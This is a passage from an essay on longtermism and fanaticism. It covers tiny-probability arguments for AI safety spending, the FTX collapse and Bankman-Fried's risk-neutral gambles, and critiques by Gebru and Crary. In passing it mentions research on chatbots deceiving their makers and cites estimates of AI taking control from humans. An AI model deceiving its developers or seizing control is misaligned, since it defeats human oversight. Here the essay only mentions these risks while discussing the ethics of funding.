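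Beckstead suggests that this might not matter much in practice. Later generations will be far better than people now at finding infinite goods, if there are any, so helping humanity survive may be the best way to pursue those too. He admits that this won't always work. Fanatical descendants would spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia, even if they were almost certain it was impossible. He offers no solution to the paradox, and recommends that people go on using their inconsistent principles, but "tastefully". A critic could reasonably reply that she finds it more tasteful to help the wrongly arrested.

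### A defence of fanaticism

Most philosophers who accept fanatical conclusions do so reluctantly, because expected value requires it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that even someone who rejects expected value has good reasons to accept them. In its example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. Funding the research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic considers it the better option even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

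Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but distrusts it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are errors, and the first is close to what happened to Lipps. It follows that people should take a 1% chance more seriously, but not that they should let someone die for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

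Wilkinson's argument from scale is stronger. Suppose that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If such a gamble can still be better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the number of people saved in both options by 1,000 makes the gamble no better than the certain rescue, although the two choices have the same structure. If the gamble isn't better than saving even one person, or than any benefit however small, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a tiny benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than fanaticism.

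He also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to consult Egyptologists. If value has an upper limit, how much good a donor can do depends on how much good the universe already contains, including the good in the lives of ancient Egyptians. A discovery that they were happier than historians had thought could change whether she should buy bednets or fund research, although nothing she does can affect them. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case while also holding that preferences shouldn't run in circles, that any outcome could be made better or worse, and a minimal principle about preferring options that turn out better. But he thinks a positive case for even a weak version of fanaticism needs much more contentious assumptions.

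A critic doesn't have to answer these arguments on their own terms. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies to the devil's tickets that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes rationally set it aside. They managed without it for most of history. This seems right, and it weakens any argument that present victims must be given lower priority because the expected-value formula requires it. But it leaves open how huge a value has to be before the tool fails, and the dispute about AI is largely about that.

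### Ignoring very small chances

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Part of his reasoning, as Wilkinson reports it, is that people live only once, so nobody can repeat gambles with tiny chances of success often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so their gambles can average out across the world. That reply works for separate gambles such as medical trials, but not for extinction, because everyone's efforts affect a single outcome.

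The simplest version of the proposal, ignoring every outcome with a tiny probability, fails because it can exclude too much. A 50% chance of ten happy years could play out in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so someone following this rule would ignore the whole offer. Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair called tail discounting, in which the decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and uses those at the extreme ends only to break ties.

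Suppose she counts the best and worst outcomes as extreme, up to a probability of one in 100,000 at each end. A chance just below this threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is then no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. She also hasn't escaped fanaticism, because she would still give up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads to either similarly fanatical verdicts or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

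A threshold for ignoring small probabilities can also give people an excuse to be careless. If each face-recognition search has a one-in-a-million chance of putting an innocent person in jail, an officer who ignores such chances will never see a reason to be careful, even though ten million searches would put about ten innocent people in jail.

### What "the risk is not tiny" leaves out

Beckstead wrote in his dissertation that trying to avert extinction can seem as much of a long shot as the devil's last ticket. AI safety advocates usually reply that the risk is not tiny. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control from humans. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".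 These are personal judgments, and neither is an estimate of extinction specifically. Many people in AI ethics would put the risk near zero, but anyone who accepts a figure of 10% cannot call the danger Pascalian.

Belfield gave a similar reply to Torres in 2021. Torres had complained that longtermists would trade thousands of present lives for a minute reduction in risk. Belfield answered that the probabilities were likely much higher. He cited Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers all existential risks, and suggested that the right policies, such as robust arms control, might reduce the risk by 1 to 10%.

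The Forum commenter jtm pointed out that this conflated three quantities: the total risk this century, how much a big policy could change that risk, and how much effective altruists could change it through an action open to them. Effective altruists can rarely, if ever, secure an arms-control regime by spending $50 million, but they might make one 1 to 5% more likely.

Suppose, for example, that the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and that a strong international treaty would lower it to 8%. A $50 million campaign raises the chance of getting the treaty by two percentage points, and a donor gives $5,000, a ten-thousandth of the campaign's budget.

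| | Size of the chance |
|---|---|
| Total risk of catastrophe | 1 in 10 |
| Reduction if the treaty succeeds | 1 in 50 |
| Reduction from the whole campaign (0.02 × 0.02) | 1 in 2,500 |
| Reduction from the $5,000 gift | 1 in 25 million |

A career can make a larger difference, but its chance of success is still small. If 10,000 people spent their working lives on AI safety and together achieved the same two-point reduction, each would account for one chance in 500,000.

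So the reply that the risk is not tiny addresses the objection that AI catastrophe is science fiction, but not the objection to giving up a certain rescue for a one-in-25-million chance of making a difference. jtm thought longtermists were committed to the trade Torres described unless their spending cut existential risk by much more than 0.001% per $10 million. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is 0.001% per $1 billion, only a hundredth of that rate. As jtm added, the trade may still be reasonable.

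The total risk does matter in two ways. If a given sum removes a fixed proportion of the risk, it achieves a hundred times as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 0.1%. The total also affects what someone who ignores small chances may leave out. A 10% chance of catastrophe is far above any sensible threshold, so if she applies the threshold to what may happen to the world, she must count both the catastrophe and a slight change in its probability. She can ignore the gift only by applying the threshold to the difference she makes herself, which is the reasoning that excused the careless officer.

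### Votes, seat belts and galaxies

People accept tiny chances of making a difference in other parts of life. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page compares work on long-shot causes to voting. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by $100, a vote has an expected value of $500, and few people would consider it fanatical to vote.

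The mugger's offer is improbable because his story is preposterous, and it would be no better if a million people gave him their wallets. A single vote is unlikely to decide an election only because so many other people vote, and all the votes together certainly decide who wins. AI safety is more like voting in this respect. But voters know how votes turn into a result, while nobody knows whether all AI safety work combined would lower the risk by half, by a hundredth or not at all. Voting also takes about an hour, while the donor's $5,000 could have saved a life.

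Greaves and MacAskill prefer the example of road safety. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt. They think society can affect the far future with probabilities well above one in a million, but concede that this is less clear for an individual donor. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but denies that the example justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff, because drivers wear belts to reduce their overall risk. Over half a million miles of driving, that risk is about one in a thousand. A belt that prevents a third of the deaths lowers it by one in 3,000 and takes a second or two per trip.

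Safety rules work the same way. An inspection that prevents one crash in every ten million flights will almost certainly do nothing for the next flight, but across the tens of millions of flights in a year it will save several planes. Humanity can't average the risk of an AI catastrophe over repeated trials like this.

Work for present victims often depends on small chances too. If a $5 million campaign has a 20% chance of winning tighter limits on face recognition, a $5,000 gift has about a one-in-5,000 chance of making the difference. That is 5,000 times the chance that the same gift to the treaty campaign would prevent a catastrophe. So the critic can't object to all small chances, only to those as small as the treaty gift's.

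Her objection is stronger when aimed at the size of the payoff. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour has a stranger in a pub ask a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger needs no magic powers, because he can appeal to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates similarly rely on small chances of very large payoffs. One of their examples assigns a 0.01% chance to biological humans settling the galaxy. On their figures, a $5,000 gift has a one-in-20-billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. The chance that it does so and that people then settle the galaxy is one in 200 trillion, only fifty times the credence that led Pascal to hand over his wallet.

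Someone who ignored states of the world less likely than one in a thousand would therefore count a 10% chance of AI catastrophe but not a future in which humanity settles the galaxy. If she also ignored other improbable vast futures, she would compare AI safety with bednets by counting only the people who might live on Earth. That number is much smaller, so Thorstad's objections about later risks can determine which option comes out ahead.

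## What the fall of FTX did to the argument

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most prominent believer in risk neutrality among effective altruists, and he had the money to act on it. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away nearly everything he made. 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers-advice organisation within the movement, introduced him in an interview as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later found that he had defrauded its customers. Critics had long argued that longtermism could excuse harm to living people, and now a longtermist donor had harmed perhaps a million of them.

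### From earning to give to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when William MacAskill told him about earning to give, the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the pay. He joined a Wall Street trading firm and gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research with colleagues largely from the movement. He started FTX in 2019.

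In February 2022 Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. They planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Philosophers who had argued for putting the far future first helped decide how to spend the money. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. Avital Balwit, who had defended Beckstead's passage about saving lives in rich countries, was on the staff.

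By September the Future Fund had committed about $160 million to several causes, one of which was AI. The New York Times calculated in December 2022 that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into safety-related AI projects, but $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. If the other $30 million or so all came from the Future Fund, it was a little under a fifth of what the fund had committed. Bankman-Fried's own first choice at the time was pandemics. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him where he would give his next million dollars, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried made two suggestions, both concerned with preparing for the next outbreak.

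### The collapse and its victims

Judge Parker (2026) described what the trial evidence showed when he rejected Bankman-Fried's appeal in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Bankman-Fried assured FTX's customers that the money and cryptocurrency it held for them were safe. Meanwhile, he and his co-founder Gary Wang had written special privileges for Alameda into the exchange's code, including a $65 billion line of credit. Some money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went directly into Alameda's bank account.

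Alameda's assets, mostly cryptocurrency, were worth over $40 billion after debts in late 2021 but only about $10 billion by June 2022, and its lenders began recalling their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's accounts. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy because it couldn't pay them.

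A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Some FTX customers had lost their life savings overnight. Bankman-Fried stole over $8 billion from customers and defrauded investors of $1.7 billion and lenders of $1.3 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*).

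Most FTX customers have since got money back, and how much they lost depends on the date used to value their holdings. The bankruptcy court used prices from the day FTX filed, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. Customers with small claims, who were the great majority, were due about 119% of that value, or roughly $20,000 per bitcoin, in payments that began in February 2025. By then a bitcoin cost more than $90,000. A customer who had left dollars on the exchange therefore came out slightly ahead after waiting more than two years, while one who had left bitcoin recovered less than a quarter of what the coins were worth by then.

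Bankman-Fried's $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic ended up worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, Courthouse News reported. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, notes that the stake helped substantially to fund the customers' restitution. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that the jury should have heard more about them.

Parker replied that this was irrelevant, because customers were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money, however sincerely he meant to return it. Kaplan had told the jury that if Bankman-Fried deceived people in order to take their property, even for a time, "no amount of honest belief" that they would benefit in the end could excuse him. The law of fraud thus already contains a limit that expected-value reasoning lacks, since taking customers' money by deceit is fraud even if the money earns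 a good return.

Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and the forfeiture, as Law360 reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

### Betting the world

The best-known evidence about how Bankman-Fried reasoned comes from the interview with Cowen, ten months before the collapse. He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, and said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

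Bankman-Fried accepted the "pure hypothetical" without ever giving a plain yes. He wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, which would make the prize worth less. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

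Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2%. After *n* rounds the expected number is 1.02ⁿ, but anything survives only if the player wins every round, which has a probability of 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
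| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

After ten rounds the expected value has risen to about 1.22 times what it was at the start, and the chance that nobody is left is 99.88%. A risk-neutral player cares about that chance only because it affects the expected value. Even after ten wins she has no reason to stop, because she is choosing between 1,024 Earths for certain and a 51% chance of 2,048, which is the same bet on a larger scale. Playing another round always raises the expected value, yet if she always plays another, she is certain to lose everything eventually. Cowen was alluding to this when he mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a coin-tossing game whose expected winnings are infinite although hardly anyone would pay much to play it.

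Excluding tiny probabilities, the usual remedy for fanaticism, doesn't help much here, because each round has a 51% chance of winning. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a thousand would turn down eleven rounds if she had to commit to them in advance, since her chance of winning them all is about one in 1,650. But if she could decide round by round, she would never face a chance small enough to ignore.

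The bet also depends on what Beckstead called Additionality, the assumption that extra good lives make the world better. Suppose eight billion people live on each Earth. The first round kills 3.92 billion people in expectation and creates 4.08 billion, for a net gain of 160 million. The eight billion people now alive gain nothing, and each takes a 49% risk of death so that strangers can come into existence. On a person-affecting view, the bet is a catastrophe from the first round. It shows how a theory can give everyone equal weight and still treat the living as replaceable.

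Bankman-Fried accepted something close to this elsewhere in the interview. Cowen suggested that because people can be replaced by having more children, "we can grow utils more easily than save them" (utils are units of welfare). Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why research into extending life did not seem pressing to him, though he acknowledged that going without it harms people.

A longtermist can refuse the bet and keep most of her view. She might hold that a second Earth adds less value than the first, or that it is right to be cautious about outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows people to give worse outcomes extra weight. In one simple version, the player squares the probability of winning before multiplying, so the first round is worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 Earths, far less than the one Earth she already has. If anything, this caution makes preventing extinction more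 urgent, because extinction is the outcome she most wants to avoid.

Most longtermists also think this way in practice. They want to reduce the chance of extinction, and Cowen's game raises it to 49%. Greaves and MacAskill do not insist on risk neutrality, and Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse the reckless theories that recommend such gambles. Anyone who agrees with Wilkinson that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives will find it harder to say what is wrong with continuing to play.

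Risk neutrality is much easier to defend for an ordinary donor than for Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022) contrasted keeping money with giving it away. A person choosing between $1 million for herself and a 10% chance of $15 million would sensibly take the million, because the other $14 million would make little difference to her. But a charity can use the fifteenth million nearly as well as the first, so a donor might prefer the gamble, which is worth $1.5 million on average. This reasoning holds when she is one of many donors making independent bets, but it was wrong for Bankman-Fried, who supplied so much of the movement's money that his losses hurt hundreds of projects. He seems to have partly understood this, since he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2022 that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented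 among "the most and maybe least successful".

### Gebru's essay

On 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired. Gebru, one of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, had helped to show that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She had also co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

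She observed that journalists were scrutinising effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried but had paid less attention to its influence on AI. In her view, wealthy believers, including Bankman-Fried, were funding a race to build ever more powerful systems in the name of preventing an AI apocalypse, and those systems were already harming marginalised people. She named OpenAI and Anthropic as products of this thinking. One of her examples was an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The Future Fund was sponsoring it, and the organisers were offering $100,000 in best-paper prizes, more than she had seen in any academic field.

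Gebru's essay is mainly about money and research. Other critics drew broader conclusions from the scandal, and people often conflate three that could each be true without the others: that longtermist reasoning permits harming people now, that FTX's money bought influence over AI research, and that nobody should trust the movement's judgment.

### Does the reasoning permit theft?

The evidence that Bankman-Fried's moral views permitted theft is fairly good. Ellison testified at the trial that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds did not work. She said he believed the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most utility, and that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". She also recalled him saying that he would flip a coin that destroyed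 the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. Judge Kaplan cited this at the sentencing as a sign of how Bankman-Fried approached risk.

MacAskill answered that effective altruism had always rejected this way of thinking. In *What We Owe the Future*, his popular book on longtermism published three months before the collapse, he had written that naive calculations which justify a harmful action by its good consequences "are, in practice, almost never correct", and that "plausibly it's wrong to do harm" even when the harm would bring about the best outcome. He quoted these passages on Twitter the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He said that if there had been fraud, Bankman-Fried must have thought himself above such considerations. He also acknowledged that FTX had gained goodwill from its association with MacAskill's ideas: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I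 am ashamed."

The two passages make different claims. One says that people who think a theft will do good have usually miscalculated. Suppose a trader believes he has a 90% chance of saving his firm if he secretly borrows $8 billion from customers, after which he will give $20 billion to charity. If he fails, the customers lose their money. He reckons the expected benefit as

0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion = $17.2 billion.

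If his real chance of success is 20%, the same calculation gives minus $2.4 billion, before he counts the ruined grantees or the damage to everyone associated with him. People in his position are often overconfident, and they have strong selfish reasons to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, similarly argued in 2008 that because power corrupts human judgment, people who reason their way towards a harmful act for the greater good should distrust that reasoning.

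But a warning about miscalculation is a weak safeguard when the stakes are astronomical. On Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the future, $1 billion well spent on AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation. Someone who believed that figure could allow for a lot of overconfidence, scandal and lost trust and still conclude that he should steal the money to fund it.

MacAskill's other claim deals with this, because it amounts to a side-constraint, a limit on what people may do to others that holds even when breaking it would produce more good. Greaves and MacAskill include such limits in their argument about what people ought to do. A longtermist who accepts them can say that Bankman-Fried had no right to give away his customers' money, however much good it might have done. The FTX case is therefore an argument against treating expected value as the whole of ethics, as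 Bankman-Fried apparently did, but not against longtermism in general.

MacAskill qualified his claim with the word "plausibly", though, and the movement's record before 2022 was less clear than his answer suggested. In a 2014 paper on career choice, he argued that it could be right to take a lucrative job in a morally controversial industry and donate the proceeds, partly because someone else would otherwise do the same work and give less. That is far from defending fraud, but it does mean looking past what a job does and considering the total effect, a habit Bankman-Fried took to an extreme.

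Some people in the movement had seen the danger. In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in a post called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that it is risky to maximise anything when nobody is sure what should be maximised. He thought effective altruism had avoided serious trouble mainly because its members were too moderate to follow its core idea without limit. After the collapse Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of the foundation's grants, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that either was bad.

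Side-constraints answer only part of the charge about present victims. They would have protected FTX's customers, whom Bankman-Fried robbed, and they would forbid a longtermist to have Angela Lipps jailed for the sake of the future. But her complaint against longtermist donors, if she has one, is that they would rather spend their own money on something else, and a rule against theft doesn't forbid that.

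### What moved him

The case is evidence about longtermism only if longtermism contributed to the fraud, which is uncertain. Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on property, political donations and lavish living as well as on investments, and much of it went to repay Alameda's lenders. Parker said he used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". Many people in finance who were not longtermists have also used clients' money to cover trading losses.

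A few days after the bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox. She asked whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said that wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He later said he had meant corporate public relations, not his giving. Either reading is possible, and he had reasons to say both things.

There is also evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere. He had donated money for a decade and kept a vegan diet, and colleagues said they had heard him defend utilitarianism in private, where it won him no publicity. Michael Lewis, who spent months with him for the book *Going Infinite* (2023), thought him sincere. The most likely account may be that he cared about doing good, liked power and risk, and had adopted a moral theory that rarely gave him a reason to stop.

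MacAskill came to doubt that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation. In 2024 he cited the business scholar Eugene Soltes, whose interviews with white-collar criminals suggest that they seldom weigh the risks against the benefits before they break the law. This would make the fraud weaker evidence about expected-value reasoning, because Bankman-Fried wouldn't have been using it. But that is only partly reassuring for the movement, because he had spent years telling interviewers that he put numbers on things. If he didn't do so when it mattered most, other people committed to calculation may not either.

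### What the money bought

Gebru was right that Future Fund money reached AI research. The fund sponsored the NeurIPS workshop and paid for researchers, prizes and fellowships, in a field so small that $30 million made a noticeable difference. Money on that scale affects which questions young researchers think they can make a living studying. A graduate student in 2022 had somewhere new to apply for funding to study how chatbots might deceive their makers, but not to study wrongful arrests.

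The Anthropic investment gives Gebru's argument more support. Bankman-Fried's $500 million made up most of a $580 million funding round in April 2022, when the company was about a year old. Anthropic said it was building large language models in order to make AI safe, and Gebru objects to that combination. But his shares carried no votes and he had no seat on the board, so he bought very little control. Larger investors, including Amazon and Google, soon put in billions of dollars for ordinary commercial reasons, and companies would very likely be racing to build such systems even if FTX had never existed.

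Concern about extinction spread after FTX went bankrupt. ChatGPT appeared on the day Gebru's essay came out, and within a year the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement on the risk of extinction and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. As a rough test of how much the money mattered, this shows that the concern could continue without Bankman-Fried's donations. Philanthropy may still have had an influence, since other wealthy longtermists were still giving. The loss of one donor also doesn't settle whether longtermism suits the interests of its rich backers more generally, as the philosopher Alice Crary and Torres contend.

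### Whether to trust the movement's judgment

In March 2022 MacAskill tried to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Court filings later made the messages public.

About half of Alameda's staff left in 2018 after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had told leading effective altruists, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that he was dishonest and took reckless risks. This was a reason to be careful about making him the public face of the movement, even though FTX did not exist yet and the warnings did not amount to knowledge of the later fraud.

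Soon after the collapse, Cowen wrote that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they could not have been closer to it. This made him sceptical about their ability to predict existential risk in general.

Longtermists have a reasonable reply. Bankman-Fried hid the fraud from them, and professional investors with more access and more to lose missed it too, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, which wrote off more than $200 million. Judging whether a friend is lying takes different skills from judging whether a machine-learning system can be controlled, and many of the people who worry about controlling such systems, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have nothing to do with effective altruism.

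This reply works for the general claim that AI could be dangerous, but less well for the particular numbers that longtermists use to rank causes. Anyone who uses those numbers for AI safety has to trust the judgment of the people behind them. Those people had known Bankman-Fried for years, had heard complaints about him and depended on him for money, and they still misjudged him badly. A critic can fairly ask whether they are any better at noticing when a project they like has a 49% chance of backfiring. That is a reason for more caution about their estimates, and it would apply equally to a group that had trusted a dishonest donor to fund bednets.

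### After the collapse

The Future Fund's whole team resigned in the week of the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired staff or turned down other jobs. Others had to consider whether to return money they had spent, since it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related groups, agreed in 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, which was all it had received from FTX and the fund in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants for a time and set a higher standard for later ones, because there was much less money for the same projects.

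The collapse made longtermist philanthropy more concentrated. Before it, applicants rejected by Open Philanthropy could try the Future Fund. Afterwards Moskovitz was again by far the largest donor, so the movement was as dependent on one fortune as before, though a different and more reliable one.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards. The charity began turning its projects into separate organisations, so that a disaster at one would be less likely to bring down the rest. These changes were sensible but mostly concerned legal structure and conflicts of interest, and none gave the people affected by longtermist spending, present or future, any say in it.

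Public argument changed more. Few longtermists now recommend risk-neutral ambition as enthusiastically as they did in early 2022. In a note added to its interview with Bankman-Fried, 80,000 Hours withdrew its endorsement of him as a model, and the host published clarifications of his own views on diminishing returns and risk aversion. Critics could now cite a real longtermist who would gamble with other people's lives, and the game with the two Earths became a standard example, usually without Bankman-Fried's caveats.

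The fall of FTX left the philosophical case for longtermism roughly where it had been. Bankman-Fried's fraud did not change how many people might live in the future, how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how strong a moderator's claim to treatment is. The scandal also did not move AI safety down the movement's list of priorities. In 2025 the careers organisation that had once held Bankman-Fried up as an example announced that it would concentrate on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

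## The charge that longtermism serves the powerful

Longtermism might suit the rich better than it suits the people AI harms now, even if Sam Bankman-Fried had never been involved. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls the suspected fraud at FTX a sideshow, because she thinks longtermism would be corrupt even if everyone in it obeyed the law. She objects to its method of reasoning. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to its origins, which they trace to the eugenics movement, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to how few people decide which risks matter. Critics also cite what particular longtermists have said or done, and it isn't always clear whether this counts against the person or the view.

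### What a detached view leaves out

Longtermists compare outcomes from what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, from which everyone counts equally. Defenders think this impartiality is longtermism's best feature, but Crary thinks it makes longtermists unable to recognise injustice.

She argues that anti-racist and Indigenous movements protest lasting violence against a particular group and the failure to repair it. Nobody can understand such a wrong without knowing its history and how present institutions keep it going. Someone who views everyone from the same great distance, and asks only how well each life goes, leaves out that knowledge and will misdescribe the suffering. Doing so may even help prolong it, since unjust institutions survive partly by hiding what they do to people.

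Two Dutch families might each lose €30,000, one in a flood and the other to a tax authority that suspected the parents of fraud partly because of their nationality. If both families suffer equally, a total of welfare counts their losses as equal. The total leaves out that the government wronged the second family and owes it an explanation as well as money. It also leaves out that the government will do the same to others unless it changes how it chooses whom to investigate.

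Crary is right about what the total leaves out, but someone who uses totals can still learn about it. A longtermist can find out why officials suspected these parents, and she has good reason to, because an institution that treats foreigners as likely cheats will probably do so again. She will find it harder to hold that the injustice matters apart from the suffering it causes. Some consequentialists count injustice as bad in itself and include it in the total, but this won't satisfy Crary, who rejects the summing itself.

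She also denies that one can coherently ask in the abstract whether extra happy people make the world better, and concludes that longtermist arithmetic "simply falls apart". Her examples don't support so strong a conclusion. History is essential for understanding racism, but it isn't clear what history someone would need to judge that human extinction would be worse than survival.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, poses a dilemma for critics who say that effective altruists can't see the need for systemic change. If the evidence suggests that working for such change would do more good than the alternatives, effective altruists should support it by their own principles. If it doesn't, the critics have no basis for thinking it the better option. Crary and two co-editors had written that the movement's metrics can't quantify injustices built up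 over generations. Chappell answers that effective altruists already put rough values on humanity's entire future, so they can hardly find racism too difficult to estimate. Someone who thinks civil rights activism has greatly improved society could use its record to argue for similar activism today.

This is a good reply to the claim that the method has no room for injustice. It also means that longtermists who are willing to guess at the value of 10²⁴ lives can't excuse passing over a campaign against wrongful arrests by saying its benefits were hard to measure.

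The second half of the dilemma is weaker. A taxpayer in Fargo might think she should help Angela Lipps get compensation because her city had Lipps jailed, even if the same effort would do more good in Malawi. Chappell allows for this by suggesting that people could first meet their special obligations to remedy injustice and then give effectively with what is left, assuming those obligations are limited. Someone who thinks rich countries still owe a large debt for slavery and colonialism will expect much less to be left.

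Crary's evidence that longtermists overlook injustice comes mostly from two books, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Both authors discuss clean energy and international schemes to cut emissions, but she finds that neither really acknowledges that dealing with climate change will take deep social change, which billionaire donors would dislike. Both also rank climate change below AI because it is less likely to kill everyone, although it is already killing and displacing people, and hits racialised and Indigenous groups hardest.

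In her footnotes, however, Crary reports that MacAskill wrote that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, and that he called the damage warming may do to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice". She dismisses the remark about Shell as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities. She may be right about him. But a longtermist could share all of MacAskill's views about future people and still join a movement to close Shell down, so his omissions are only weak evidence about longtermism itself.

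### Torres's essays of 2021

Before FTX collapsed, Torres published two essays against longtermism, in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Torres argued that when longtermists speak of humanity's "potential", they mean a future of technologically enhanced posthumans spread through space, judged by something close to total utilitarianism. Torres warned that people who want that future above all else will care little about any disaster that leaves it possible, and may excuse terrible acts that protect it.

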